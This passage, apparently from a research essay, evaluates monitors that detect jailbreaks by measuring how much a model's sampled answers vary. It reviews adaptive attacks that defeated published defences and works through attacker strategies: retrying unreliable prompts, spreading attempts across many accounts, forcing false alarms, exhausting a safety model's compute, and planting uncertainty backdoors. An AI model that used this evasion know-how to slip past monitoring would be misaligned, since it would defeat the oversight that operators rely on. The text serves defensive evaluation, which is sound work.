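Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 of the recent defences they tested, including MELON. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

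In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compare five detectors that use a model's internal signals, including MTK, which they developed. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector. The table shows their estimates of how often an attack both succeeded and escaped detection.

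| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

MTK did far better than the other detectors, but these figures may not show its worst case. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report results for the attack settings that broke the model most often, and other settings might have broken it less often but escaped detection more. They did not attack SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff or JailGuard in this comparison, although they list all three as defences against adaptive attacks.

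None of the five detectors measures spread. No published study appears to have tested semantic entropy or JailGuard's divergence score against an informed attacker. For SENTRY, which measures token uncertainty, Rubenbauer and colleagues assume that attackers will not optimise prompts to evade entropy-based detection, but they warn that attackers who understand the method could learn to do so. They expect that SENTRY would then need to be combined with other signals.

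### Attackers who retry

A spread monitor is much more effective against attackers who have only unreliable prompts and so usually need several attempts. If the monitor flags each attempt with probability 0.4, five independent attempts produce at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

How much those flags help depends on how often the prompt works. The five-sample rule from earlier flags about 41% of attempts whether the prompt works 10% or 90% of the time. An attacker using the weaker prompt will almost certainly collect flags and get nothing harmful. With the stronger prompt, the attacker will more often than not get a harmful answer on the first attempt without being flagged, and so may not need to try again.

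The next table extends the calculation to an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt until a harmful answer gets through. It assumes that the operator blocks flagged exchanges but does nothing else. At compliance probability π, the attacker needs 1/π attempts on average without a monitor and 1/π⁵ with one.

| Compliance probability | Attempts, no monitor | Attempts, with monitor | Flags before the first success |
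|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 412 | 341 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Successful prompts from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* worked again about 30% of the time. A prompt with that probability of compliance would set off hundreds of flags before it succeeded, which would be a real obstacle for the attacker if the operator noticed the flags.

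To notice repeated attempts, the operator has to keep records across requests. If the system judges each exchange separately and keeps no record, an attacker who is flagged loses only that attempt and can try again. Even with records, one flag is weak evidence of an attack. If the monitor flags 5% of a harmless user's requests, that user has a 64% chance of at least one flag in 20 requests. The operator therefore has to count flags and look for similar prompts.

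The attacker can respond by spreading attempts over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this problem, which groups similar requests from different accounts and stores a suspicion score for each. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the requests together. Most traffic never reaches that review, so the delay is negligible for about 99% of it.

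Six people with full knowledge of how the system worked attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to catch hacking tasks that an attacker splits among accounts. It also flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt after changing IDs.

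Keeping records helped moderately. In simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as attack conversations, the monitor with records caught 65.8% of the hacking campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, while a monitor without records caught 55%. A language model read each conversation and gave it a suspicion score. Measures of spread could supply those scores instead, but Brown and colleagues did not test that.

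Defences that rely on records of past queries also have limits. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports weaknesses caused by how these defences group queries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only after the fact, and notes reports of attackers who use many accounts in different locations. Records also don't cover attempts made elsewhere, so someone who perfects a jailbreak on a private copy of the model, or gets a finished one from someone else, may succeed on the first recorded attempt.

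### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can also try to make the monitor flag other people's harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that this works on trained classifiers. They assumed an attacker who can tamper with the template that a victim's software adds to every prompt. A short, innocuous-looking insertion made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of harmless requests.

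They did not test spread monitors, which could be easier to abuse in this way. The inserted text would only have to make the answers vary to trigger a monitor that compares content, and many harmless requests already do that. A monitor that compares stance would be harder to trigger, because some of the answers would have to be refusals. An attacker who can tamper with the model's training could also plant a backdoor that raises uncertainty on command, which Zeng and colleagues showed is possible.

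Attackers can also try to exhaust the monitor's computing resources. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks on safety models that reason about an agent's actions. Material that the agent retrieves makes the safety model reason for far longer than necessary, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. When the safety check runs out of resources, a system that lets requests through loses its protection, while one that blocks them denies service to ordinary users.

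A spread monitor multiplies computing costs even without a special attack. If it samples nine extra full answers to each request, an attacker who spent $1,000 at the Fable 5 customer prices used earlier would cause about $6,400 worth of extra sampling. Limits on answer length and requests per account would reduce the damage. Sampling only the prompts that a less expensive check flags would also help, unless the attacker learned to trigger that check too.

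### A fair test

A fair test would compare a spread monitor with an operator's other options: no monitor, a trained classifier, and a rule that flags an exchange if any sampled answer is harmful. The test should set every monitor to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary instructions, Gradient Cuff flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts but 12% of harmless prompts containing sensitive words.

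Tests of the monitor should use attackers who know the statistic, the threshold and the number of samples, and should include people as well as automated searches. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Each attacker should get the same number of attempts against every system. Each prompt should count as one attempt, however many answers the monitor samples in response. Since retrying changes the result so much, the researchers should report success after one attempt, after ten, and after all the allowed attempts. They should also run the test with and without suspending accounts after repeated flags.

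An attack should count as successful only if the answer that reaches the user is harmful, because a harmful sample that the system discards hurts nobody. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automatic judges, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Researchers should also count undetected successes directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate them by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses. This is accurate only if successful attacks are as easy to detect as failed ones, which is not true of a spread monitor. Suppose half of a set of jailbreaks always work and the other half work 30% of the time. The average success rate is 65%, and the five-sample rule misses 59% of attempts, so multiplying gives 38%. But 50% of attempts actually deliver an unflagged harmful answer, because the rule misses all the reliable prompts.

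Finally, the researchers should retest each winning prompt many times with new random samples. Against the five-sample rule, a prompt that works half the time gets through about once in 32 attempts, so a long search will find some prompts that got through by luck and would usually fail if reused.
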